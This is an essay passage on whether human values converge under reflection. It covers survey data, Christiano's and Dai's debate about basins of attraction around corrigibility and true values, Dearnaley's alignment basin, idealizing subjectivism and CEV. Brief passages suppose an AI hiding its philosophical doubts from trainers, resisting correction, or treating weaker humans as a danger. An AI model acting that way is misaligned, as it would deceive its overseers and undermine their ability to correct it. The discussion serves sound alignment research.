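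Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among countries that had taken part in the survey repeatedly, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of unusual countries joining. They also found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) described something similar in Europe between 1990 and 2014, when formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western views while a new cultural divide opened elsewhere on the continent. This looks a little like the bounded-confidence model, with agreement inside clusters and distance between them, although the surveys don't record who listened to whom.

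Forty years of divergence don't rule out convergence later. Suppose two countries both start at 0.3 and are moving toward 0.9, but one closes 40% of the remaining distance every decade and the other closes 10%. The gap between them grows to 0.18 after one decade and 0.32 after four, then shrinks to 0.21 after ten and 0.07 after twenty.

Jackson and Medvedev found that the divergence was slowing, as this explanation would predict. But the explanation can't account for Australia and Pakistan, which moved in opposite directions on obedience. If they share an end state there, at least one of them is approaching it indirectly.

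Talhelm prefers the opposite explanation. He suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the money, education and choices to express values they already had. In his account, poverty had kept small cultural differences from showing, and wealth makes them grow. Hong Kong and Canada became richer at a similar rate after 2000, but the share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. In renormalization terms, Talhelm is proposing that some differences between cultures lie in relevant directions.

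His own evidence comes from China, where some regions traditionally grew wheat and others grew rice, which requires neighbours to cooperate on irrigation. Talhelm compared each province's history of rice farming with signs of collectivism in the census, such as grandparents living with their children and grandchildren. The correlation was 0.18 in 1982 and 0.38 in 2020, although rice and wheat provinces started with similar incomes and both became much richer. This suggests that modernization hasn't erased the old difference. It is less clear whether modernization has enlarged the difference, because with only about thirty provinces, a rise of this size could be chance.

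Researchers also disagree about whether values are diverging within countries. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend, with citizens' values growing apart in some countries and closer together in others. Algan and Chatain (2026), in *Le schisme intérieur*, used the same survey to compare Western Europe, North America, and Central and Eastern Europe, and concluded that Western societies are increasingly fragmented. Both findings could be true, since the West is only part of Jackson and Medvedev's sample. If Algan and Chatain are right, a national average describes a Western country's values less well than it used to.

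Each wave of these surveys interviews a new sample of people, so a country's average can change because old people die, migrants arrive or parents teach their children differently, even if nobody has reconsidered their views. The surveys therefore measure how much populations agree with each other and how their averages change, but they provide little evidence about the hypothetical, better-informed reflection that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on.

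Education might seem to come closer to that, since it gives people knowledge and practice in reasoning. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared more and less educated people in 95 countries, using nearly 270,000 answers to the World Values Survey. In 70% of the countries, the more educated people had values significantly closer to those of the United States. Income and social status showed no such pattern.

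This could mean that people with more knowledge tend towards the same values. Muthukrishna instead suggests that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins and pass on Western values along with mathematics. In DeGroot's model, schools everywhere would then be giving extra weight to the same distant participant. The data compare groups of people at a given time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a third, that people who already hold such values stay in education longer.

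## Whether distorted values correct themselves

People can agree on values that all of them would reject if they thought longer or better. More reflection would correct the mistake only if their current values lie in the basin of attraction of better ones. AI safety researchers have argued about how wide that basin is because a powerful AI could help people correct their mistakes or make the mistakes permanent.

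### Christiano's basin around corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers don't have to make an AI perfectly corrigible. Most AIs, he reasoned, would build successors that share their own preferences. If such an AI has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, it passes the error on, and later generations may add errors of their own. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want its understanding of them improved.

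Suppose Ruth, the overseer, gives a fish's pain a weight of 0.4. Each AI builds the next one with a random error of about 0.02 in this weight. If every AI copies its own weight, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the weight is typically about 0.2 away from Ruth's. If every AI first moves its weight halfway to Ruth's, the typical distance stays near 0.023. Christiano compared the first process to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

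He called this a simplification and accepted that some small changes to an AI's design would still lead it off course. He also thought corrigibility was fragile in an AI that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, since a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries. He preferred an AI that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences. Such an AI switches off when she presses the off button because that is what she wants then.

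*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, since other goals can give it reasons to resist correction. Harms expects a nearly corrigible AI to help people make it fully corrigible, but unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that almost nobody had tested the proposal. The claim that corrigibility has a basin of attraction therefore rests on argument.

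### Dai's reply

Wei Dai's 2022 reply to Christiano, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, treats the overseer and her AI as a single agent whose preferences may be a distorted version of what the overseer truly values. Suppose Ruth gives a fish's pain a weight of 0.4 but would give it 0.9 if she had reflected well. A corrigible AI would bring its own weight close to 0.4, and the gap of 0.5 between her present and reflected views would remain. Dai argued that to conclude such an AI is safe, we seem to need a second broad basin, around Ruth's true values, that draws her and the AI in together.

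But a second basin would also help approaches that compete with Christiano's. In ambitious value learning, an AI works out what people value and acts on it directly. If true values had a broad basin around them, an AI that had learned them slightly wrong could move towards them, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. Dai concluded that people persuaded by Christiano should perhaps pay more attention to other approaches.

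This symmetry requires the value-learning AI to keep revising what it has learned. One commenter thought such an AI was more likely to lock in its best guess, which corrigibility was meant to prevent. Dai answered that a corrigible AI could also lock in mistakes, because its overseer might have bad meta-level values. He added that people could at least inspect a value learner's meta-level values and perhaps notice that they were unsafe. The commenter also suggested that many people would accept a future with somewhat distorted values as safe if the distortions weren't permanent. Dai's requirement is stronger, since he wants the process to reach correct values.

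### Errors in the rule that corrects errors

Dai listed three kinds of distortion. The first is wrong object-level values, such as giving too much weight to a contemporary ideology and too little to other moral concerns. The second is wrong meta-level values, such as a lack of interest in opposing arguments or a willingness to coerce people with different moral beliefs. The third is ignorance or carelessness in new situations. People may not know which changes to their own minds are safe, or how to treat messages an AI has optimized to persuade them.

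Someone with a wrong object-level value can still hear the argument that would correct it. A careless step in moral reflection may be harder to undo, because it can change the person who would have to notice the mistake. If Ruth has her brain altered so that nothing troubles her, the alteration won't trouble her either, and she may see no reason to reverse it.

A wrong meta-level value weakens the process of correction itself. Let e be the size of a person's error in her ordinary values and m the size of her error in her meta-level values. Both run from 0, for no error, to 1, the largest possible. Suppose that each round of good reflection halves her errors and that bad habits of thought reduce this effect:

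e' = (0.5 + m)e
m' = (0.5 + m)m

Any result above 1 counts as 1. The same factor appears in both lines because a person has to use her habits of thought to improve those habits. Ruth starts with terrible moral opinions and fairly good habits, while her sister starts with nearly correct opinions and a strong dislike of doubt.

| Round | Ruth's e | Ruth's m | Her sister's e | Her sister's m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
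| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ruth's errors vanish and her sister's grow to the maximum. The border of the basin is at m = 0.5 for every value of e, so a person can recover from any error in her ordinary values, but only if the error in her meta-level values is below 0.5.

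These formulas are invented, like the toy map, and real cases are less tidy. An ordinary value can resist correction, as when a religion teaches that doubting it is a sin. Other people can correct someone who no longer corrects herself, unless she has stopped listening to them or has the power to silence them.

### Sound principles of learning

The AI researcher Abram Demski replied to Dai that there is probably a broad basin if people are careful enough, though he described it as "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". The basin in the example has this shape.

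Demski imagined an AI that tries to work out values roughly as people do. It looks for mistakes in its reasoning, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake. If it starts close enough to sound principles, it may remove mistakes faster than it adds them. He thought that people are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about specific moral questions, and that they can see which principles prove useful in practice.

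In the example, this claim means that m is usually small and easy to check. That is plausible for reasoning about facts, since someone who ignores evidence will make bad predictions. Moral reasoning gets much less feedback of this kind. Ruth's sister could be an excellent engineer who tests every bridge she designs, and still regard moral doubt as weakness without ever learning from her work that this is a mistake.

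Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time people were working on how AI should handle meta-level values and on metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning good. He wrote that without more effort, people would have to be lucky enough for the basin of attraction to be thick in every dimension.

Other commenters proposed different reasons for optimism:

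- One thought that all of Dai's distortions could be checked against reality. This works only for distortions that rest on false beliefs, and the sisters' dispute about the death penalty showed that not every moral disagreement does.
- Another pointed out that a person who removes a contradiction from her values ends up with simpler values, so a preference for simplicity might draw people in. But simplicity often doesn't determine which of two conflicting values should go. Freivogel's simulated agents still reached many different equilibria when simplicity had the most weight.
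- A third argued that people's deep preferences are facts about them, which a sufficiently capable AI could discover. Each AI in a long chain would look back at the same people, so all of them would be unlikely to make the same mistake. This supports Christiano's basin, but it assumes that Ruth already has a definite deep preference about fish. The commenter allowed that things could go wrong if the AIs nudged people towards different preferences, which is close to Dai's worry about persuasion.

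Another commenter doubted that "true values" means anything other than the values people reach when they reflect in the way they would most endorse. This is close to idealizing subjectivism, the view that a person's idealized values determine what is valuable for her. On this definition, true values can't exist without a basin. But the same person might not end up in the same basin if she reflected twice, and other people might end up in different ones.

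### Outcomes that nobody living in them would correct

Overseers correct a corrigible AI, and the AI in turn helps build the society in which the next generation grows up. One commenter in Dai's thread thought it would be astonishing if this loop had only one stable outcome after many generations, even if the AI never deceived anyone.

The people living in any stable outcome would approve of it, because otherwise they would correct the AI and the outcome would change. Each step on the way might also look reasonable at the time. The commenter wondered whether some of these outcomes could be terrible by our standards, and whether we would be right rather than the people who approve of them.

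The commenter considered two reasons why future people might disagree with us. They might be better informed and better at reasoning, in which case we should probably defer to them. To check this, we could imagine giving the facts and memories of both sides to someone a little more intelligent than either and letting her choose between them. Alternatively, future people might be damaged, like people who spend their lives stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted electrodes. To test for this, the commenter suggested asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild a civilization, and choosing the future that preserves this ability whenever we face a choice.

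The survival test would exclude the electrodes, but it would miss most moral mistakes. Societies that kept slaves, for example, survived for centuries. The more intelligent judge has the same problem as Rosati's person who has lived many lives, because her own character will affect which side she finds convincing.

### The robust values hypothesis

The robust values hypothesis claims that there is a broad basin around a privileged part of human values, roughly the part that we would be happy for a very powerful AI to pursue. Unlike a basin of attraction, this basin is a set of values that are all safe targets for such an AI, including those that differ a little from the ideal. The values of an AI in this basin don't have to move toward the ideal. If it always gave a fish's pain a weight of 0.85 when 0.9 was correct, the result might still be good.

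Tolerance and self-correction could each exist without the other. If the tolerance were wide enough to include people's present distorted values, a corrigible AI could be safe even if those values never improved.

One argument for the hypothesis is that the privileged values might be a natural abstraction. Critics reply that there may be basins around many good and many bad sets of values, with no reason to expect just one. They also suggest that evolutionary pressure to cooperate could produce a broad concern for the survival of one's group, but that the details would be specific to humans.

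One defender argued that any agent in an unpredictable world does best by helping others, because others then have an interest in keeping it alive. An objection is that this holds only between rough equals, since an AI that could defeat everyone else would gain little from their help and might see them as a danger.

### Dearnaley's basin around alignment

Roger Dearnaley starts from an older idea about value learning: an AI designed to learn human values will move towards them if it starts close enough. He extends this to any capable AI that is close enough to being aligned, which here means having the values that its makers would want it to have. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, he argues that such an AI could work out four things:

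1. Fallible humans built it, so its goals may be wrong.
2. Those humans would want its goals to match theirs.
3. Any mismatch is a design flaw, to be corrected like a flaw in any other manufactured object.
4. It should be unselfish and do what humans want when that conflicts with what it wants.

An AI that accepts these points would set out to learn human values. He thinks the basin is moderately large, because the points are all obvious and can be stated in 231 words, and that missing it would be a basic design error.

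In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley breaks the argument into smaller steps. The AI must be willing to change its goals. It can't judge a change by its current goals, because by that standard keeping them would always look best. It must also care about what people want, and its revisions must make progress without taking it out of the basin. He assumes a direction of improvement but not a perfect final design. If two directions seemed equally good at some point, the AI would be stuck until people resolved the ambiguity. Given the models with many end states, we might expect this to happen often.

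The weakest step in Dearnaley's argument is from the AI's purpose to its motives. He says that evolution gives living things their purposes, and that manufactured things inherit theirs from their makers. But people who know that evolution shaped them to reproduce still use contraception, and an AI could likewise know what its makers intended and want something else. Dearnaley accepts that an AI with no interest in what people want is outside the basin. His argument thus explains how an AI that already cares could become better aligned, but not how to make it care.

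He also admits that it would be circular to assume that the first dangerous AI will have competent designers, since they will build it before anyone has mastered alignment. As evidence that the basin can be reached, he asked GPT-4 whether people would want an AI with mistaken goals to correct them. GPT-4 answered yes and listed several methods, so he concluded that it was probably in the basin already. The answer shows that GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge, but an AI could know what people want without being motivated to correct its goals.

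Even if Dearnaley is right, Dai's problem remains. Dearnaley recommends that the AI learn the values of "all living humans, ignoring their mistakes of course", but someone still has to decide which of those values are mistakes.

### Dai's position since 2025

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), Dai listed the safety of humans and AIs as a combined system among the problems he has tried to make clearer to others. He argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that explaining such obscure problems is more important than working on them directly, partly because developers are unlikely to adopt solutions to problems they don't understand.

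That December he raised a new difficulty in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*. Philosophers haven't agreed on what values are, so a good reasoner should be uncertain about it, but an AI that is uncertain about it can't be sure that serving people is right. For example, if there is an objective morality, the AI should perhaps follow it when people get it wrong. Training an AI to be certain that it should serve people may therefore suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, or teach it to hide its doubts. A corrigible AI would also often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters, which would be hard to justify to an AI that understood them better.

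This is a problem for Demski's hope of an AI with sound principles of learning. The training that makes the AI safe could damage the principles it needs to find its own mistakes and ours. A reply to Dai suggested separate systems, with some doing philosophy and others acting for people or following instructions. The person who proposed this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict. People would still have to judge the philosophy, and their meta-level values would affect which results they accepted.

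Dai wrote that he was unsure how much the argument should change his mind, but it reduced his hope for AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy. His other main hope was a lasting pause in AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that addressing some risks may require a pause of several decades, because defending people against AI persuasion may depend on progress in metaphilosophy, which could take that long.

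Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a 2026 interview with Dai, also asked whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions could stop any group from making its values permanent, people would have more time to correct their mistakes, and a narrow basin would be less dangerous.

### Measuring the width of a basin

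To measure how wide a basin is, researchers have to push a state away from its attractor and see whether it returns. The commenter who doubted that "true values" has any other meaning suggested holding moral reflection retreats, surveying people beforehand, and checking whether clusters in their answers predicted the values they ended up with. If so, their reflection probably has several basins. But people who sign up for such a retreat probably enjoy having their views challenged, so the study would miss people with the meta-level values most likely to prevent recovery.

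Researchers could distort a language model's values on purpose, training one copy to hold a single wrong moral opinion and another to dismiss arguments against its own views. They could then give the same arguments to both copies and to an unaltered one. If both distorted copies returned to the unaltered copy's values, that would suggest a broad basin of attraction, at least for that model. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing the true values, but it couldn't show that the unaltered copy had them.

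Random distortions would be a poor test if the basin is thin in only a few directions. Suppose values vary along 100 independent directions and the basin extends a distance of 0.5 in one of them but much farther in the rest. A random push of length 1 typically moves the state only about 0.1 in the thin direction, and the chance that it leaves the basin is less than one in a million. Thousands of random tests would almost certainly find no failures, although a push of 0.6 in the thin direction would cause one. Researchers therefore have to test the directions they suspect are thin, and meta-level values are the natural place to start.

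Another 2026 interview from Forethought discussed such an experiment, in which researchers would give AIs different epistemic constitutions (written principles for how to reason) and see whether their conclusions converged. Fin Moorhouse doubted that an AI's repeated evaluation of its own reasoning would work as well as it needs to. The interview also raised the problem that we might not recognize an AI that was better at philosophy than we are. Training that rejects moral conclusions because they seem strange to people could then lock in mediocre ones.

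Dearnaley proposes asking models about every step of his argument to see which steps they understand. Researchers would also have to test whether a model acts on what it understands. For example, they could give it a goal, tell it the goal was a mistake, and see whether it helps them change the goal when it could easily avoid doing so.

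## Choosing among several end states

Suppose that Ruth thinks for many years about how to treat fish, and that she could settle on any of three sets of views, depending on which arguments she happens to meet first:

| | Angling for sport | Eating fish that died painlessly | Letting a caught fish suffocate for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Ruth | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Moderate Ruth | wrong | fine | wrong |
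| Lenient Ruth | fine | fine | wrong |

Each of these Ruths has heard every argument and stands by her conclusions. The present Ruth, who has hardly begun to reflect, must decide today whether to support a ban on angling. If she wants to act on her idealized values, she needs to know which of the three Ruths holds them, or what to do if none has a better claim than the others.

### Idealizing subjectivism

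Some people doubt that anything is valuable independently of what people care about, but still think a person can be wrong about her own values. Many of them accept idealizing subjectivism. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) defines this as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desire or approval, after some idealizing procedure. The word "because" separates the view from moral realism, on which moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist could agree that ideally informed people want what is valuable, but would say they want it because it is valuable.

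Carlsmith's simplest example is Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Alfred doesn't know that aliens built Doggo as a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way, so his concern is a mistake by his own standards.

Most cases are harder, because people's values are a mix of desires, habits and conflicting intuitions. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. If we made Clippy cleverer, we could look there to check that its goal hadn't changed. We can't check a person this way, because the idealizing procedure itself turns the mix into definite values. Suppose that a certain novel makes its readers egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic, and that an altruist learns it would convert her too. Egoism is right for her if reading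 the novel is part of her idealizing procedure, but not if the novel is a kind of brainwashing.

Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. The choice might not depend on the person if the procedure gives her full information. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive candidate, since someone who knew everything would have no reason to wait for further news. But a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines and who can't explain its appeal to the present Joe. Full information may also leave conflicts between values unresolved. If the facts Ruth knows now don't settle how she should weigh simple principles against her intuitions, it is unclear why more facts would.

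She could instead use whichever procedure she favours now. But she may be torn between several or, like the man Carlsmith imagined, favour a different one after a different breakfast. Her view of which preference best represents her may change in the same way, so the choice of procedure can diverge just as its results can. Relying on her present preference would also mean she could never be wrong about procedures, yet some people would choose one that locks in their ignorance, and we may want to call that a mistake.

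The remaining option is to use the procedure she would favour if she were idealized. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what she would favour. We could require only that a procedure win the approval of the person who has been through it, but Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". The simulated sisters in the trolley example illustrate this. Ruth gave a lot of weight to simple principles, while her sister gave more to her original judgments. We can score both end states by both sets of weights:

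| | By Ruth's weights | By her sister's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's end state | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
| Her sister's end state | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |

Each sister can truthfully report that her own way of reflecting led to the better result.

Carlsmith also imagined defining value as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. But he saw no reason not to use a hundred copies or a billion years, and compared the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. A commenter suggested taking small steps instead, with each slightly improved self choosing the next improvement. The commenter thought this would work for obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction, but would soon leave only hard questions about which idealizations are best.

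### Under-defined values and too many ideal selves

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* makes the difficulties more concrete by describing a procedure in detail. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which provides the options, and a strategy for using them. In his favourite environment, a person lives in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser. She can talk to simulated historical figures, or find out what a copy of her would have valued if it had read the same philosophers in a different order. At the end she must state her values precisely.

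Gloor's strategies range from open-minded to conservative. An open-minded person gathers information and puts off forming convictions, while a conservative one protects the convictions she has. Everyone has to become more conservative eventually to finish reflecting, but Gloor thinks there is no correct moment for this. Setting up the retreat also requires many judgments. If someone goes alone, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she brings friends, she may want to please them. Because nobody in the retreat needs rescuing, she may be less likely to devote herself to relieving suffering than she would be at home. Gloor argues that if she trusts herself to decide all this, she may reasonably trust some of her present moral convictions too.

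Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if even all the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers. She might learn everything and remain undecided, or, like Ruth, reach different conclusions in different runs of the procedure and be equally confident each time. Gloor sees nothing wrong with accepting this knowingly, but he sees a problem if the person avoided forming convictions only because she expected reflection to reveal a unique answer.

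Philosophers who study reasons for action similarly worry that idealization produces too many ideal selves. One philosopher's example is Greenie, who wants friends, good health, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she might become a conservationist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist. Idealization removes some desires, such as the wish to drink a glass of petrol that she mistakes for gin, but it also adds options she never considered. The eco-terrorist would despise the comfortable life of the conservationist, who would be horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence.

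Greenie could follow the ideal self who most resembles her, but several may resemble her equally. It is also unclear why resemblance should count, since she turned to ideal selves because her present self makes mistakes. She could let her ideal selves vote, which would probably rule out terrorism. But they might support the winning option for incompatible reasons, and she would have no practical way to work out the result.

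### Acting only where the end states agree

All three Ruths condemn letting a fish suffocate for no reason, so the present Ruth can safely condemn it too. Yudkowsky built coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) around a more elaborate version of this rule. He described three quantities that should make an AI more cautious about acting on what people would want:

- Spread is high when the result of extrapolating someone's wishes is unpredictable or random. Yudkowsky's example is a person who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Ruth has spread about angling.
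- Muddle, as before, is self-contradiction.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need long education and argument first, and long if the result would be incomprehensible to her, as galaxy Joe's favourite world is to Joe.

For Yudkowsky, people's wishes cohere when many of them strongly want the same thing, with little muddle or spread, and few strongly object. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can understand today, he thought the AI shouldn't fill people's lives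 with cheesecake but probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

This rule protects people from an AI that is confident about a strange future, but it works less well for a dispute like Ruth's. Strict Ruth and moderate Ruth object to angling, while lenient Ruth objects to banning it, and either objection could count as a "no". If the AI does nothing because they disagree, people go on angling, as lenient Ruth wants. The rule therefore favours whatever would happen without the AI.

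End states may also agree on very little. In Freivogel's simulations, for each set of arguments, every sentence appeared in at least one end state, and so did its negation. People who acted only where all the end states agreed would therefore never have acted. Carlsmith is more hopeful about a single person. He thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they differed otherwise, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Such agreement excludes many foolish lives but doesn't help him choose among the sensible ones.

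Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and came to think that the first version of the procedure shouldn't require compromise, because people who wanted to abolish the requirement would need a compromise to do it. He kept the requirement as something humanity might choose later.

### Weighting end states by their basins

Another approach gives more weight to end states with larger basins of attraction. Suppose that 45% of Ruth's possible starting points lead to the strict view, 20% to the moderate view and 35% to the lenient one. The strict view has the largest basin, which suggests following it. But if we take each question separately, 65% of the starting points lead to condemning angling and 55% lead to accepting painlessly killed fish. Those are the opinions of moderate Ruth, whose basin is the smallest. So even if we know the sizes of the basins, we still have to decide how to combine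 the views.

The sizes of the basins depend on how we measure starting points. Suppose we score how much a person cares about fish from 0 to 1, and everyone below 0.6 ends up lenient while everyone above it ends up strict. If all scores are equally likely, the lenient basin is 60% of the total. Now suppose we measure the same people by the share of their income they would give up for fish, and this share is the square of the score. The border is then at 0.36, so if all shares are equally likely, the lenient basin is 36% of the total and the strict one is larger. The border still separates the same people, but we have spread the starting points differently.

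For humanity, we could avoid this problem by counting the people who are alive, each at her own starting point. That amounts to an election in which everyone votes as she would after reflecting. We would still need a rule about who has a vote, and Yudkowsky points out that it isn't clear how to extrapolate the wishes of infants or of people with brain damage. Ruth has only one starting point, so we would have to weigh the different courses her reflection might take, and someone would have to decide how probable each is.

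Even if we could agree on those probabilities, the most likely end state may not be the best one to choose. A view might be rare because reaching it takes unusually careful thought, or common because people drift into it when they are tired.

### Fixing one procedure in advance

If people agree on a procedure before anyone knows the result, they can accept the answer as fair, because nobody has rigged it. The answer is also definite if the procedure leaves nothing to chance. In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers have to fix at least a first procedure, and he suggests a way to choose a fair one. He imagines terrorists who are building a powerful AI and are wise enough to fear their own mistakes. One asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that would help even someone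 who is deeply wrong. Then they realize they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate everyone's wishes and not trust his own.

This test excludes procedures that simply favour their inventor, but many others would pass it and could lead to different end states. People might also be able to predict where each procedure leads, which would give them a motive to argue for the one that suits them.

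Fixing a procedure also prevents anyone from correcting it. Suppose Ruth chooses a procedure and then learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes. Carlsmith thinks this could be a good reason to doubt the procedure. If the procedure is fixed, she can't revise it, so an early mistake could determine everything that follows.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid such mistakes by preferring procedures that can replace themselves, so he wanted to extrapolate humanity as a whole at first. People could later decide together to give each individual control over her own future. But if the AI extrapolated every person separately from the start, nobody could change the rules for how individuals affect one another.

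### Leaving the choice to the person

Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose her values. He imagines someone who has full information and believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Her reasoning is circular, because what she would do is try to do what she should do. He calls this attitude passive, because she treats her own values as something to look up. In his view, even a unique idealized self wouldn't bind her. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

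The philosopher who invented Greenie proposes a more limited kind of choice, the trusteeship solution. If Greenie could survey all her ideal selves, she would choose one, and she should do what that one would want her to do. She can have the final say despite the flaws that made idealization necessary, because idealization has already corrected the mistakes of all the candidates, so any of them would be a reasonable choice. Once she has chosen, she can't switch whenever she likes, because a later idealization would start partly from that commitment.

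Letting Greenie choose her ideal self works only if she would make the same choice whenever she was asked. If her choice depended on something trivial, such as what she ate for breakfast, the problem would return, as it did with the choice of procedures. She might also choose the eco-terrorist because she found that self thrilling, and she would have no reason not to, since all the candidates are equally ideal. Even a steady choice might depend on how someone described the candidates to her.

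Humanity would find this harder than Greenie would, since billions of people would have to choose together. They would need a voting procedure, and they may disagree about which one to use. Carlsmith points out that they can't settle that disagreement by voting under the best procedure.

### Whether convergence would be a sign of truth

Moral realists can reply that these rules don't address the cause of the disagreement. If a moral truth exists and careful reflection tends to find it, people who still disagree after long reflection must have made mistakes, and they should look for those mistakes instead of choosing among end states. If people everywhere came to agree, that truth would explain why.

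This reply assumes that reflection can find the truth. Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think a person's idealized attitudes always converge on the truth from realists who think they may not. If the second group is right, two people could reason perfectly and still disagree, and one or both would be wrong without having made any mistake they could find. Carlsmith once thought idealizing subjectivism was a safe working assumption in either case, because reflecting as well as we can is our best chance of finding the truth if there is one. He later became less confident, partly because he doubts that "reflecting as well as we can" describes a definite procedure.

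Convergence is stronger evidence of moral truth when it would be unlikely without it. Suppose we think it equally likely that reflection tracks moral truth and that people only share a psychology. If people have a 90% chance of converging in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, seeing them converge should raise our confidence in moral truth from 50% to 60%. Convergence between people and creatures with a completely different psychology would be much stronger evidence. If a shared bias had only a 5% chance of producing it, our confidence should rise to about 95%.

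A large basin of attraction does not by itself show that an end state is correct. Carlsmith imagines a machine that makes people feel blissful and leads everyone who spends time in it to see such bliss as the highest good. That view's basin would include anyone who tried the machine. He also imagines an idea that captures every version of him on the way to full information. A realist could say that the idea was false, though she might not be able to tell. An idealizing subjectivist would struggle to explain what was wrong with it.

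Gloor compares complete moral views to mountains hidden in fog, where the fog is our ignorance. If the fog clears and everyone sees a single mountain, moral realism is true. If several appear, there is more than one defensible morality, although what look like separate mountains may turn out to be parts of a single one. He thinks someone who doesn't prefer any of the mountains has little to lose by reflecting as if realism were true. But someone already devoted to one would lose something real by giving it up to search for a single true mountain. He compares this person to a runner who trains for marathons while knowing that sprinters are athletic too.

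### Whether people would converge

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether humanity would reach the right values under good conditions. They look for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. These people must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and not only to serve a cause they happen to think best.

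People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but the essay gives several reasons not to expect this agreement to last. Health is useful for almost any goal, so people can value it for different reasons. People who value only pleasure and people who value satisfying preferences would both cure diseases first. With much more advanced technology, the first group might want a life of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second would not. People also hide or change unusual views under pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

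The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. So we can't infer from today's agreement that people would agree after much more reflection. But the comparison assumes open ground with no attractors. In a valley that drew both walkers towards the same river, a long walk could bring them together, and we can't tell from today's agreement whether moral reflection has such an attractor.

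Moorhouse and MacAskill think that past moral progress is weak evidence too. Modern people judge that values have improved because their own values are modern. The spread of liberal values may be an accident of which countries industrialized first and won wars, or it may depend on economic conditions that advanced AI would end. Some past progress came about because oppressed groups spoke up for themselves, but chickens can't do this, and humans kill some 200 million of them a day.

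Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that superintelligent advisers could resolve some moral disagreement by correcting many factual and logical errors. But people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting might still reach different views without making such errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if moral realism is true, the correct view may be too alien to motivate people, and if it is false, people who start from different values are unlikely to converge on anything specific. Both think it more plausible than convergence that a minority would want what is best and would trade with everyone else. But such bargaining could go badly if some groups threatened to destroy what others value.

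In April 2026, Moorhouse discussed the essays with readers in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He suggested that people who want the future to keep recognizably human values might be able to trade with people who expect a great future to have radically different ones. Someone could also consider the future great as long as her own corner of it went well and nothing terrible happened elsewhere. If most people think this way, several end states could exist side by side.

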